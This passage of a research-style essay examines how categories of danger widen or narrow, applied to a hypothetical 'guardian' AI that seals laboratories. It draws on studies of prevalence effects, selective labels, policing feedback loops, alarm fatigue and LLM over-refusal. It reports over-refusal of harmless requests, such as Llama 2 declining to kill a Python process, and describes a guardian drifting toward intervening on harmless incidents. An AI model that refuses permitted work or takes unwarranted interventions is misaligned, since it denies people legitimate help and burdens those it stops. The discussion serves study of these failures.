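Suppose the invented guardian worked this way, with w at 0.5, and acted whenever J was at least 0.6. Take ten incidents, one at each rating from 1 to 10. An incident rated 7 is six ninths of the way up the range and ranks above six of the other nine, so R, F and J are all 0.67 and the guardian acts. An incident rated 6 has a J of 0.56, so the guardian only files a report. The guardian therefore acts on incidents rated 7 or higher, as it should.

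Now suppose that serious incidents become rare and the ten ratings are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10. The range is the same, so R doesn't change for any rating. But an incident rated 5 now ranks above seven of the other nine.

| Rating | R in both sets | F, one incident at each rating | J, one incident at each rating | F, mostly minor incidents | J, mostly minor incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
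| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Incidents rated 5 and 6 now reach the guardian's threshold for action, although that threshold is still 0.6. The guardian could therefore act on the same freezer failure that it used to leave to the laboratory's staff.

In this version the scores change and the threshold stays the same. Many researchers instead describe prevalence-induced concept change as a shift in the threshold, and yes-or-no answers can't easily distinguish the two. In the experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people rated how similar colours were without ever naming a category, and their ratings still changed if 90% of the colours came from one side. That suggests the colours had come to look different.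 But the same research also found that range-frequency theory and a rival theory, in which people adjust their threshold slightly as they go, could both predict the size and timing of the shift in naming colours, so repeating the original effect won't decide between them.

It is also unclear how long people take to form a sense of the context. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, asked 27 people to sort numbers into five bins, and the average number in each bin was much the same after five numbers as after thirty. People evidently form working categories very quickly. However, the mix of numbers stayed the same throughout each set of thirty, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep those early categories if it changed.

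### When the effect disappears or reverses

If range matters, stretching it should be able to cancel the effect. If the guardian's scale didn't stop at 10, we could replace the incident rated 10 in the second set with one rated 18. The ranks would stay the same, but an incident rated 6 would be only five seventeenths of the way up the range. Its J would fall from 0.72 to 0.59, below the cut, and the J of an incident rated 5 would fall to 0.51.

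Levari tested this idea on people in 2022. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reports that the shift shrank or disappeared when he made the rare category more extreme as well as rarer, which kept the borderline cases in the same relative position. This result is the strongest evidence for the range-frequency account, but the carry-over account might also explain it if a very blue dot affects the next judgment more than a moderately blue one does.

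A more serious limit is that the effect depends partly on feedback. Long before the dot experiments, researchers studying rare targets had found the opposite effect. In a simulated baggage check, people missed a much larger share of guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags than in 50%, mainly because they became less willing to call anything a weapon. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that one important difference was whether people learned if they had been right.

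Lyu and her colleagues repeated the dot experiment online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person did the task once with feedback after every dot and once without. Without feedback, they called more dots blue when blue dots were rare, as the Harvard students had, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same in both cases.

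The researchers propose that people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. Imagine someone who misjudges 10% of the blue dots and 10% of the others. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, this person makes five misses and five false alarms, and says "blue" 50 times. If only 10 are blue, the person makes one miss and nine false alarms, and says "blue" 18 times. With feedback, the person sees that nearly all the mistakes are false alarms and becomes stricter about calling dots blue. Without feedback, the person can notice only that "blue" has become an unusual answer, and may suspect that their standard has drifted and start saying "blue" more often.

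Feedback can also have a lasting influence. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had done the task with feedback didn't widen the category after the feedback stopped. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found something similar when 803 people, from doctors to novices, judged whether photographs showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. After a set with feedback, people were more reluctant to report cancer in the next set if cancers had been rare in the first, and readier to report it if they had been common. The length of the delay between the two sets made no significant difference.

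Experiments with real images have so far shown little sign of widening. In Wolfe's study, people without feedback were very slightly more willing to report cancer when it appeared in 20% of the photographs than when it appeared in 50%, a difference that could easily have been chance. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify a type of abnormal blood cell. Neither group shifted significantly without feedback. With feedback, both became stricter when the abnormal cells were rare, though the professionals shifted less than the novices. These results count against the idea that rarity widens every category. However, both studies lowered the share of real cases only to 20%, while Levari and colleagues went down to 6% for dots and faces and about 4% for research proposals,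 so a larger drop might have had a clearer effect.

After reviewing earlier work, the blood-cell researchers conclude that the widening is most reliable when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are, and have no clear standard for what counts. The case of the Harvard students who were warned that blue dots would become less common is consistent with this, because they didn't know by how much and had no agreed standard for blue.

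What people are judging also seems to matter. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Ammalainen and Eppinger, summarises a 2022 study of young women by Sean Devine and colleagues as showing that people who see fewer overweight bodies start to judge some average bodies as overweight. When Devine and colleagues repeated the work with young men in 2024, changing the prevalence of muscular bodies affected the men's judgments of body size, but changing the prevalence of thin bodies did not. Albrecht and Spektor overstate this result by treating it as an absence of the effect in men. The result is still hard to explain with a theory based only on ranks and ranges, because men can presumably rank thin bodies as well as women can. Perhaps people's judgments shift more readily on dimensions that their culture has taught them to compare.

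### A small network that shifted the other way

None of this shows that a machine would behave similarly. Albrecht and Spektor tested the idea on a small recurrent neural network, which processes cases in order and keeps some memory of recent ones. They chose it because it compares each case with its recent neighbours, roughly as range-frequency theory says people do.

The network had to learn to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into two categories, those above about 0.5 and the rest. In the version that imitated the human experiments, the first 500 training numbers came evenly from the whole range, and 90% of the next 500 came from the lower half. The researchers then tested the network without feedback. It did well with both categories on an even mix of numbers. When high numbers were rare, it found only 61% of them, though 99% of the numbers it classified as high belonged there. A network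 with the human tendency would have found nearly all of the high numbers but also included many that didn't belong.

When 90% of cases come from the lower half of the range, there are nine times as many just below the correct boundary of 0.5 as just above it. A small network can't place the boundary perfectly, and putting it slightly too low gets nine times as many cases wrong as putting it too high by the same amount. Training that counts every error equally will therefore push the boundary up, into the rare category.

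The same goes for truly ambiguous cases. As in Elkan's example of threats that become less common, an incident that used to have an even chance of being a threat is probably harmless when threats are rare, so a system optimized only for accuracy will call it harmless. Such systems become stricter about what counts as a threat when threats become rare, as do people who receive feedback.

That resemblance suggests a weakness in the comparison. Albrecht and Spektor liken their test to the human experiments without feedback, because the network got none during testing. But in training it had received the correct label for every case, which is a form of feedback. The Harvard students never learned the experimenters' definition of blue. So the network may be closer to the people in the feedback condition. If so, it behaved as one would expect from the human results.

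The network was also tiny. The main version had one hidden unit and processed five cases at a time, although the researchers got similar results with other settings. They acknowledge that more complex systems might behave differently, but they do establish that learning from a sequence, with some memory of it, isn't enough to produce the human effect.

A narrower category would be a problem for a guardian, since a system that misses 39% of real threats is failing at its only job. Designers could correct this by making a miss count for more than a false alarm in training, in line with the cost rule. That would push the boundary back towards the common category, and if they overdid it, the guardian's category would end up wider than they intended. Rarity would then have caused the widening only indirectly, through the designers' correction.

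### AI judges that keep their verdicts

The human effect needs some kind of memory. Unlike this network, a large language model with fixed parameters that sees each case in a fresh conversation has no previous case to carry over and no recent range to compare with. Its verdicts may vary a little at random, but a run of mild cases can't make them drift.

There is also evidence that these models don't readily change their standards, even when asked. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, studied 13 AI judges, which are language models that grade material for other systems. Here, the judges decided whether a user's request was safe. In one experiment, the researchers added a note explaining a local term or event mentioned in the request. The judges kept their verdicts in more than 70% of cases on a set of 779 requests and answers in French, Arabic,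 Korean and Japanese.

Keeping the same verdict after reading the notes isn't by itself a fault, because the notes didn't change the correct answer and a judge that already understood the term had no need to change its verdict. The judges changed their verdicts about twice as often on a set of English requests containing slang and events from after July 2024, which many of them had probably never encountered. The notes made them somewhat more accurate on these requests.

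Changing the definition was a better test of rigidity. The researchers gave the judges new rules, for example that any mention of self-harm was now safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. To follow the new rules, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual set, but on average they changed about 5%. They were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. They seem to have mostly applied a boundary learned in training and made little use of the written policy.

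The judges responded to the changed definitions more than twice as well when the researchers asked them to sort into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", without mentioning safety. The judges therefore understood the new rules to a fair degree, but their learned category of "unsafe" resisted change.

If a guardian's category of threat hardly changes when someone rewrites the definition, it probably won't change just because clear threats have been rare for a week. The same stability is a problem if the category was too wide when training ended, because a legislature couldn't count on narrowing it by changing the text of the mandate.

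The study doesn't settle whether rarity affects such models, because the researchers never varied how common unsafe requests were. No one seems to have published a test of a current language model using Levari's procedure. Such a test would be easy to run because Levari and colleagues have published their materials. A researcher could give a model the research proposals one by one in a long conversation, with its earlier verdicts still in view, and make the unethical ones rarer as the conversation went on. Giving the same model each proposal in a separate conversation would show how it judges them without any context. If it rejected more of the ambiguous proposals only in the long conversation, it would have something like the human effect.

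The long conversation matters because a guardian would probably need a memory to connect a theft at one laboratory with an odd purchase at another. A system that keeps its past cases in view could compare new cases with them. It is unknown whether it would compare them as people do, and the earlier results are mixed.

### A guardian that succeeds

Levari and colleagues end their paper by remarking that institutions that exist to reduce a social problem may fail to notice their own success, because they judge each new case against a background they have improved. A guardian AI would be an extreme example. If it prevented accidents by making laboratories safer, its own work would make the incidents that clearly justified its powers rare.

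The prediction for the guardian differs from the one for the students because its clear cases are already much rarer. In an ordinary year, only 20 of its 10,000 incidents rate 7 or higher, far below the 4% to 6% at which the Harvard experiments ended. An incident rated 6 already ranks above at least 98% of the others, so its rank can hardly rise. If we again assume that the guardian gives range and rank equal weight, and the worst incident of the year is a 10, a 7 has a J of about 0.83 and a 6 has about 0.77, so a cut of 0.8 separates them.

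If the guardian succeeds in reducing serious incidents from 20 to two, and one of these is still a 10, the J of a 6 stays below 0.78 and the guardian behaves as before. But if no incident in a year rates above 6, the top of the range drops to 6. An incident rated 6 then has a J of about 1, and one rated 5 has a J of about 0.89. The guardian would act on all 180 incidents rated 5 or 6, although it should not act on any of them.

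For a guardian of this kind, then, the disappearance of serious cases is more dangerous than their growing rarer. The problem would be fairly easy to prevent by permanently keeping some old catastrophes and near-catastrophes among the cases used for comparison. It would be safer still to judge each incident without comparing it to others. A 1% chance of catastrophe is the same chance however quiet the rest of the year has been, so a guardian that estimates probabilities accurately doesn't need to rank incidents. A guardian that always acts on the year's 20 most serious incidents should be avoided, because it would go on intervening 20 times a year however safe the world became.

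The people who oversee the guardian are harder to change. They would read its reports and decide whether it had been right to act, probably without a clear standard for "catastrophe" and with little feedback, since after a successful intervention usually nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. People's categories widen most reliably under these conditions. If the overseers' verdicts were then used as labels to train the next version of the guardian, it could learn their wider category even if it had no tendency to widen the category itself.

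Overseers might also make the opposite mistake. People who know that threats are rare tend to miss them, and experience doesn't necessarily help. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity cards when these were rare. An overseer who has read a thousand reports of harmless freezer failures could dismiss the one that describes a real threat.

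Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing a limited number of cases with known answers into an expert's ordinary work and giving immediate feedback on those cases. A reference set could supply them for the guardian's overseers. The researchers caution that nobody yet knows how well occasional feedback works. The choice of cases would also matter, because in Wolfe's study a set of photographs with many cancers, shown with full feedback, made people more likely to see cancer in the next set. Overseers who practised mainly on real catastrophes might likewise see more catastrophes in their ordinary reports.

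## Unequal costs of error and missing evidence about false alarms

Under the cost rule, an ideal judge demands more evidence when threats are rare. People who call more cases threatening as threats become rare do the opposite. But applying the rule requires counting both missed threats and false alarms, and false alarms are often hard to count because stopping something usually removes the chance to see whether it was harmless.

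### How much evidence to demand

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgments, has a version of the cost rule that makes the effect of rarity visible. Let p now stand for prevalence, the share of all incidents that are real threats. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence about one incident: it is how many times more common such details are among real threats than among harmless incidents. Before anyone looks at the details, the odds of a threat are p / (1 − p). Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards, and acting is cheaper on average when those odds exceed C_FA / C_miss. So the guardian should act when:

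likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FA / C_miss)

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of incidents are real threats, sealing the building is justified when the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If only 1% are, the ratio must exceed 99 × 0.01, or 0.99. A freezer failure with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 therefore justifies sealing it at a prevalence of 10% but not at 1%. In both cases, the probability of a real threat must exceed about 1%, but the guardian needs stronger evidence to reach that cut-off when it starts from a lower probability. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the same point about scientists, who need to know the base rate as well as how bad each kind of error is to decide how much evidence to require.

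Getting the penalties wrong can easily cancel this effect. If the guardian learns from penalties and its overseers discover only one false alarm in ten, the average penalty for a false alarm is a tenth of what it should be. At 1% prevalence, this lowers the criterion from 0.99 to 0.099, almost where it stood when threats were ten times as common. If the overseers never discover false alarms, the criterion falls to zero and the guardian acts on everything, which is Elkan's limiting case. This example doesn't show whether people who train AI systems penalise the two errors so unevenly.

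An inflated estimate of C_miss works the same way, and for extinction the estimate has no obvious upper limit. Someone might count the eight billion people now alive, then add the generations who would never be born, and reach a figure thousands or millions of times larger. The fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% multiplies the criterion by eleven, but a thousandfold increase in C_miss divides it by a thousand, leaving a criterion of about 0.001. If the prevalence of threats is above zero, a large enough C_miss can outweigh their rarity.

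One reply is that false alarms can have enormous stakes too. A guardian that wrongly seals a laboratory might end work on a vaccine that humanity later needs. If each false alarm has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to extinction in some such way, C_FA rises along with the value placed on survival, and the ratio C_FA / C_miss cannot fall below one in a million. At 1% prevalence, the criterion would then level off at about 0.0001. That is still extremely low, and nobody knows the real chance, but ignoring that chance makes the guardian too ready to act where the stakes are highest.

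### Learning from what is left alone

The guardian could usually find out whether a laboratory needed sealing only by leaving it alone. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000) named this kind of learning problem in *Apple tasting*. The learner sees a series of apples and must either taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. For the guardian, a rotten apple is a real threat and tasting means leaving an incident alone, so a discarded good apple is a false alarm that nobody discovers.

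Their main result is that learning is still possible, at a price. Take a learner that, if it always found out the truth, would make at most M_miss misses and M_FA false alarms. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the earlier proof that a modified version of this learner, finding out only what it tastes, can expect to make at most this many mistakes in T cases:

M_miss + 2√(T × M_FA)

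The original learner makes at most nine mistakes, five misses and four false alarms, however many cases it classifies. The modified one may make 405 mistakes in 10,000 cases and 4,005 in a million. The total keeps growing, but as a share of cases it falls from about 4% to 0.4%.

The square root comes from balancing wasted tastes against repeated false alarms. The learner has to taste some apples it expects to be rotten, or it would never discover its false alarms. If it tastes them with probability q, it wastes at most about qT tastes and repeats each false alarm about 1/q times before discovering it. The sum qT + M_FA/q is smallest when q is √(M_FA/T). For 10,000 cases, that means tasting 2% of the suspect apples, and each term is 200. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that the learner could choose which suspect apples to taste by a fixed rule instead of at random, with a slightly weaker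 guarantee.

The bound gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, but for a guardian a wasted taste is a missed threat, so up to 200 of its mistakes could be catastrophes that it allowed in order to learn. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, there are endless kinds of apple and exactly one is rotten. The learner can taste everything until it meets the rotten kind, so it makes only one mistake. In another, exactly one kind is good, and the mistakes keep growing with the number of cases. The first problem is easier by the usual standard, but a guardian would much prefer the second, because the single mistake in the first could end the world.

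The guardian would also learn very little from occasional exceptions. To test whether incidents rated 7 have a 1% chance of catastrophe, it would have to leave about 300 of them alone and see no catastrophes before 1% began to look implausible. If 1% is correct, leaving 300 alone would cause three catastrophes on average.

### Records with half the answers missing

Missing outcomes also make it harder to check a system against past decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how court records show whether a defendant failed to return for trial only if a judge released that defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medicine has long had a similar problem, because doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients they already have some reason to test.

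The gap affects strict and lenient systems differently. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted software to judge applications for small loans. The records showed whether borrowers repaid loans that a human officer had approved and the software would have refused, but they contained no repayment data for loans that the officer had refused and the software would have approved.

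For the guardian, this means that overseers can use past records to test a wider category but not a narrower one. If a new version would act on incidents rated 5, they can look up what happened when the old version left such incidents alone, and they will find that nearly all ended without harm. But after the new version has been running for several years, anyone who proposes raising the threshold back to 7 has no recent evidence of what happens when incidents rated 5 are left alone. One-sided feedback by itself therefore does more to preserve a wide category than to create one.

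The line for what counts as a threat can drift if the overseers respond only to mistakes they can see, since all of those are misses. Of the 180 incidents a year rated 5 or 6, at least one in a thousand should end in catastrophe, so a miss should occur about every six years. If the overseers lower the line to 6 after one miss and to 5 after another, nothing that happens later will give them a reason to raise it. If they also counted the 5s and 6s that proved harmless, they would see that the ratings were right.

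Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around the gap with a method they call contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and a stricter judge releases 70 out of a similar 100. The software picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to keep in jail. Researchers know how many of the remaining 70 failed to return, so they can compare the software's results with the stricter judge's.

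With a single guardian, there would be no lenient judge to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the standard statistical corrections assume every case had some chance of entering the data, and cases that everybody blocks have none. The data can therefore only narrow the answer to a range. D'Amour, drawing on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains that this range is as wide as the set of cases that the old system blocked and the new one would allow. If the old guardian acted on 200 incidents and its proposed replacement would act on only 20 of them, the other 180 might all be false alarms avoided or, in principle, catastrophes allowed.

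Retraining doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulates a lender that made a one-time change to its approval criteria. Every later model kept rejecting everyone in one group of applicants, because nobody in the group received a loan and so the group supplied no new data. The lender's own data would have given it little reason to worry. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its models scored 0.790 on that data, compared with 0.774 without the change. On a fair sample of all applicants, they scored 0.638, compared with 0.756 without the change. Similarly, if an emergency measure widened a guardian's category of threat, retraining could preserve the wider category after the overseers had ended the emergency.

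Retraining can even make a model more confident in its refusals. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay but the lender accepts only a tenth of them. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which raises the accepted group's score and lowers the other group's by the same amount. Each repaid loan therefore lowers the refused group's predicted chance of repaying. A more flexible model would not necessarily make this error. As a remedy, the researchers keep refused applicants in the training data, give each a range of possible chances of repaying, and train against the worst case in that range. They prove that the result stays within a limited distance of what complete records would produce, and that this limit tightens as the ranges narrow.

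Chien and colleagues consider accepting some people at random, or telling refused applicants what they could change to be accepted. A guardian could rarely risk making random exceptions, but it might not need to, because stopping something doesn't always destroy the evidence. Inspectors can enter a sealed laboratory and check whether the samples had thawed, and a bomb squad can open a suspicious suitcase.

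The people affected can also object. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025), a moderator who blocks whole servers says that a mistaken block is far less risky than failing to block a server that leads to harassment. But the moderator also expects to hear about mistakes, since users will ask why they have lost touch with their friends. Harassers complain too, so a complaint doesn't prove a false alarm, but it gives the moderator a reason to review the block.

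### Police who find crime where they look

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Its feedback is one-sided in a different way, because police discover crimes where they patrol and learn little about other places.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a town with one officer and two neighbourhoods as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day a ball is drawn at random, and the officer patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. The ball then goes back in the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the split of patrols settles at a ratio that depends on chance and on the starting balls. Starting with one ball of each colour makes every split equally likely,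 so the software has no tendency to converge on an even split, even though the crime rates are equal.

If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with 11%. That neighbourhood receives about 52.4% of the new balls when it has half the balls in the urn, and about 90.8% when it has 90%. Its share of new balls is always slightly higher than its existing share, so its share keeps growing. This happens whenever the crime rates differ, even slightly, and the records contain only crimes that patrols discover.

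Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop considerably. Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but an urn model updated only with crimes discovered by patrols eventually sent every patrol there. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives that area about 60%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful.

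Their correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. The extra visits then no longer add extra balls to the urn, and the mix of balls settles at the true ratio of crime rates. The same filter worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the program's predictions remained noisy. The filter can't work if the police stop visiting one neighbourhood altogether, because there would be no discoveries there to keep.

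This loop distorts the estimate of where crime happens without changing what anyone counts as a crime. With a fixed number of officers, more patrols in one place mean fewer in another. A guardian with a similar loop would intervene more often overall only if it could add inspectors whenever it found more incidents.

Later tests support parts of this account. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, where officers used patrol maps made by either software or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. The ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests in the marked areas roughly doubled on software days, but not relative to the amount of crime there. However, the software learned from burglaries and car thefts reported by the public, and Brantingham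 and colleagues warn that a system trained on arrests might do worse. The study also didn't track whether patrols became more concentrated over time. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the study was by PredPol's founders, and independent tests are scarce because the companies have not released their raw data.

Simulations have tested the loop more directly. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe work by Chapman and colleagues in which hot spots formed within 48 days even though the simulated crimes occurred at random, but did not form when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using real crime records and letting the systems learn from both reported and discovered crimes. Patrols became more unequally distributed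 among neighbourhoods in every scenario with PredPol. With an older method that maps past crime, this happened in 75% of scenarios using recent records and 37.5% using a longer history.

The direction of the drift depends on the data. PredPol mostly moved patrols towards White neighbourhoods when it was trained on all crimes, contrary to what critics of predictive policing would expect, but it moved them towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults. It was also the most accurate method in 87.5% of scenarios, so a feedback loop can coexist with good average accuracy.

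### When danger comes to seem normal

In hospitals, repeated warnings can narrow what staff treat as danger. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites counts of 950 to 987 alarms a day per patient, about one every minute and a half. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that between 80% and 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, while the nursing study cites a figure of only 15.3% for false alarms. The figures can be reconciled, because an alarm for a brief dip in oxygen that requires no treatment is clinically insignificant but not false.

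Nurses who hear this many alarms start to ignore them, a problem called alarm fatigue. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* compared it to building up a tolerance, and described a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* repeats a rule of thumb that staff respond to about 90% of alarms from a system they consider 90% reliable, and about 10% from one they consider 10% reliable.

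That would be a mistake under the cost rule. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a nurse should answer every alarm that has a 10% chance of being real. But the rule does not account for the nurse's limited time, and answering one alarm may mean neglecting another patient. A nurse who can't answer every alarm can sensibly ignore the least reliable ones, though not a random selection.

NASA's engineers and managers came to accept a danger for somewhat different reasons. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights and had tried to fix the problem. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to regard it as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. Each review compared the latest damage with what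 the previous one had accepted, so the standard could move a long way in small steps. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* gives the example of a ban on launching below 53°F, which softened into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this process the normalization of deviance and argued that it was a mistake rather than misconduct. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers together defined the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

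A safe return was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if every launch had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, there would have been a better than one-in-three chance that all 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last returned safely. NASA's feedback was one-sided in the same way as the guardian's, since NASA could see the outcome of a launch only if it went ahead. But NASA kept launching, and each safe return made the last warning look like a false alarm.

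### Which way a guardian would drift

Categories of danger tend to narrow when false alarms disrupt the decision-makers' own work and ignoring a warning usually turns out fine. False alarms interrupt nurses' work, and they delayed launches at NASA. Categories are more likely to widen when false alarms burden somebody else, when acting on a warning hides whether the threat was real, and when every miss leads to an inquiry. Reviewers who compare each case only with the last one they accepted can drift either way, so a reference set with fixed labels would have been useful at NASA too.

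A guardian that seals other people's laboratories would be under pressure to widen its category of threat, unless its designers made it count the losses of the people it stopped. If overseers had to approve every intervention, they might tire of false alarms, as nurses do. The guardian's category could then widen while the overseers' narrowed, and the yearly number of interventions might hardly change.

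## How safety training spreads refusal to harmless requests

A system's category of threat can be too wide as soon as its training ends, before feedback or missing evidence can change it. The best-studied case is over-refusal, in which a language model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, killing a Python process means stopping a computer program. When Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, asked a version of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 how to do this, it answered that it could not give advice on harming any living being, "including a Python process".

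*XSTest* (2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that researchers wrote by hand to look dangerous. One asks how to blow up a balloon, and another asks what Harry Potter's criminal history is. The researchers blame refusals of such prompts on lexical overfitting, meaning that models react too strongly to certain words and phrases.

Some newer models answered nearly all of these prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) produced 80,000 more for *OR-Bench*. They had one model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five harmless ones, then kept the rewrites that at least two of three other models judged safe. They also picked out about 1,000 hard prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused.

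### Too wide or still widening

Over-refusal shows that training can produce a category that is too wide, but not that the category keeps widening. Llama 2 is no more likely to refuse the Python question today than it was in 2023, because its parameters haven't changed. Something like concept creep would appear only if each new version refused more harmless requests than the last.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested three generations of Llama and three of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each model refused. ToxiGen contains statements about demographic groups, and BOLD contains prompts based on Wikipedia articles.

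| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | ToxiGen | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 9.8% | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 3.8% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusals fell from the oldest Llama to the newest on three of the four collections. On ToxiGen, they rose sharply and then fell most of the way back. Qwen's refusal rates were low throughout and did not rise steadily. Cui and colleagues also found that newer models usually refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors. Later versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also accepted more harmful requests, so part of that change seems to reflect a higher threshold for refusing rather than better scores. Three generations is a small sample, but it shows no sign that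 the category widens with each round of training.

Over-refusal also differs from concept creep in that its new cases may share only wording with the old ones. When the concept of bullying expands from hitting a classmate to leaving a colleague out of meetings, the new case still involves hurting somebody. Blowing up a balloon is harmless and shares only a verb with blowing up a house.

### How harmless wording becomes a cue

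Developers often teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Federico Bianchi and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this method in 2023. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that making refusals about 5% of the training data can be enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful requests. Bianchi's team also found that the training could lead models to reject safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

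A safety training example doesn't identify which part of the request made it harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but it also contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and the model learns to associate those words with refusal too. The researchers call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

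To test this, they took the harmful requests from a set of training data and had another model remove only the harmful part. A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to open one and retrieve documents legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that hardly refused anything, minimising this total:

L = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

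The loss measures how far the model is from giving the intended answer, which is a refusal for the harmful requests and a helpful reply for the harmless ones. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count.

With α at 1, the model learned only from refusals, and it refused all the cleaned-up requests. But it also refused 96% of rewrites that had little in common with the originals, so it had probably learned to refuse almost anything. This result is therefore weak evidence about cues.

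The result with α at 0.2 is more informative. The model refused 71% of the cleaned-up requests, compared with 4% before the training. When the researchers reworded them more loosely, dropping the filing cabinet and asking only about obtaining documents safely from an office, it refused 45%. Refusals therefore fell as the wording moved away from the training examples, as expected if the model had learned the wording as a cue. But 45% is still high for such mild requests. A different training method, used on Llama 2, produced the same pattern.

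The model's internal states fit this account. Each layer of a language model represents a request as a vector. Xue and colleagues measured how close ordinary requests came to the triggers in the later layers, using the same kind of cosine comparison that other researchers used to measure the breadth of words. The ordinary requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the ones it answered. But the model was trained only on refusals, and closeness to a trigger could accompany refusal without causing it.

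### What happens during fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues examined the training process itself. Each step changes the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to refuse one particular harmful request, x. The same change affects its answer to any other request, x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

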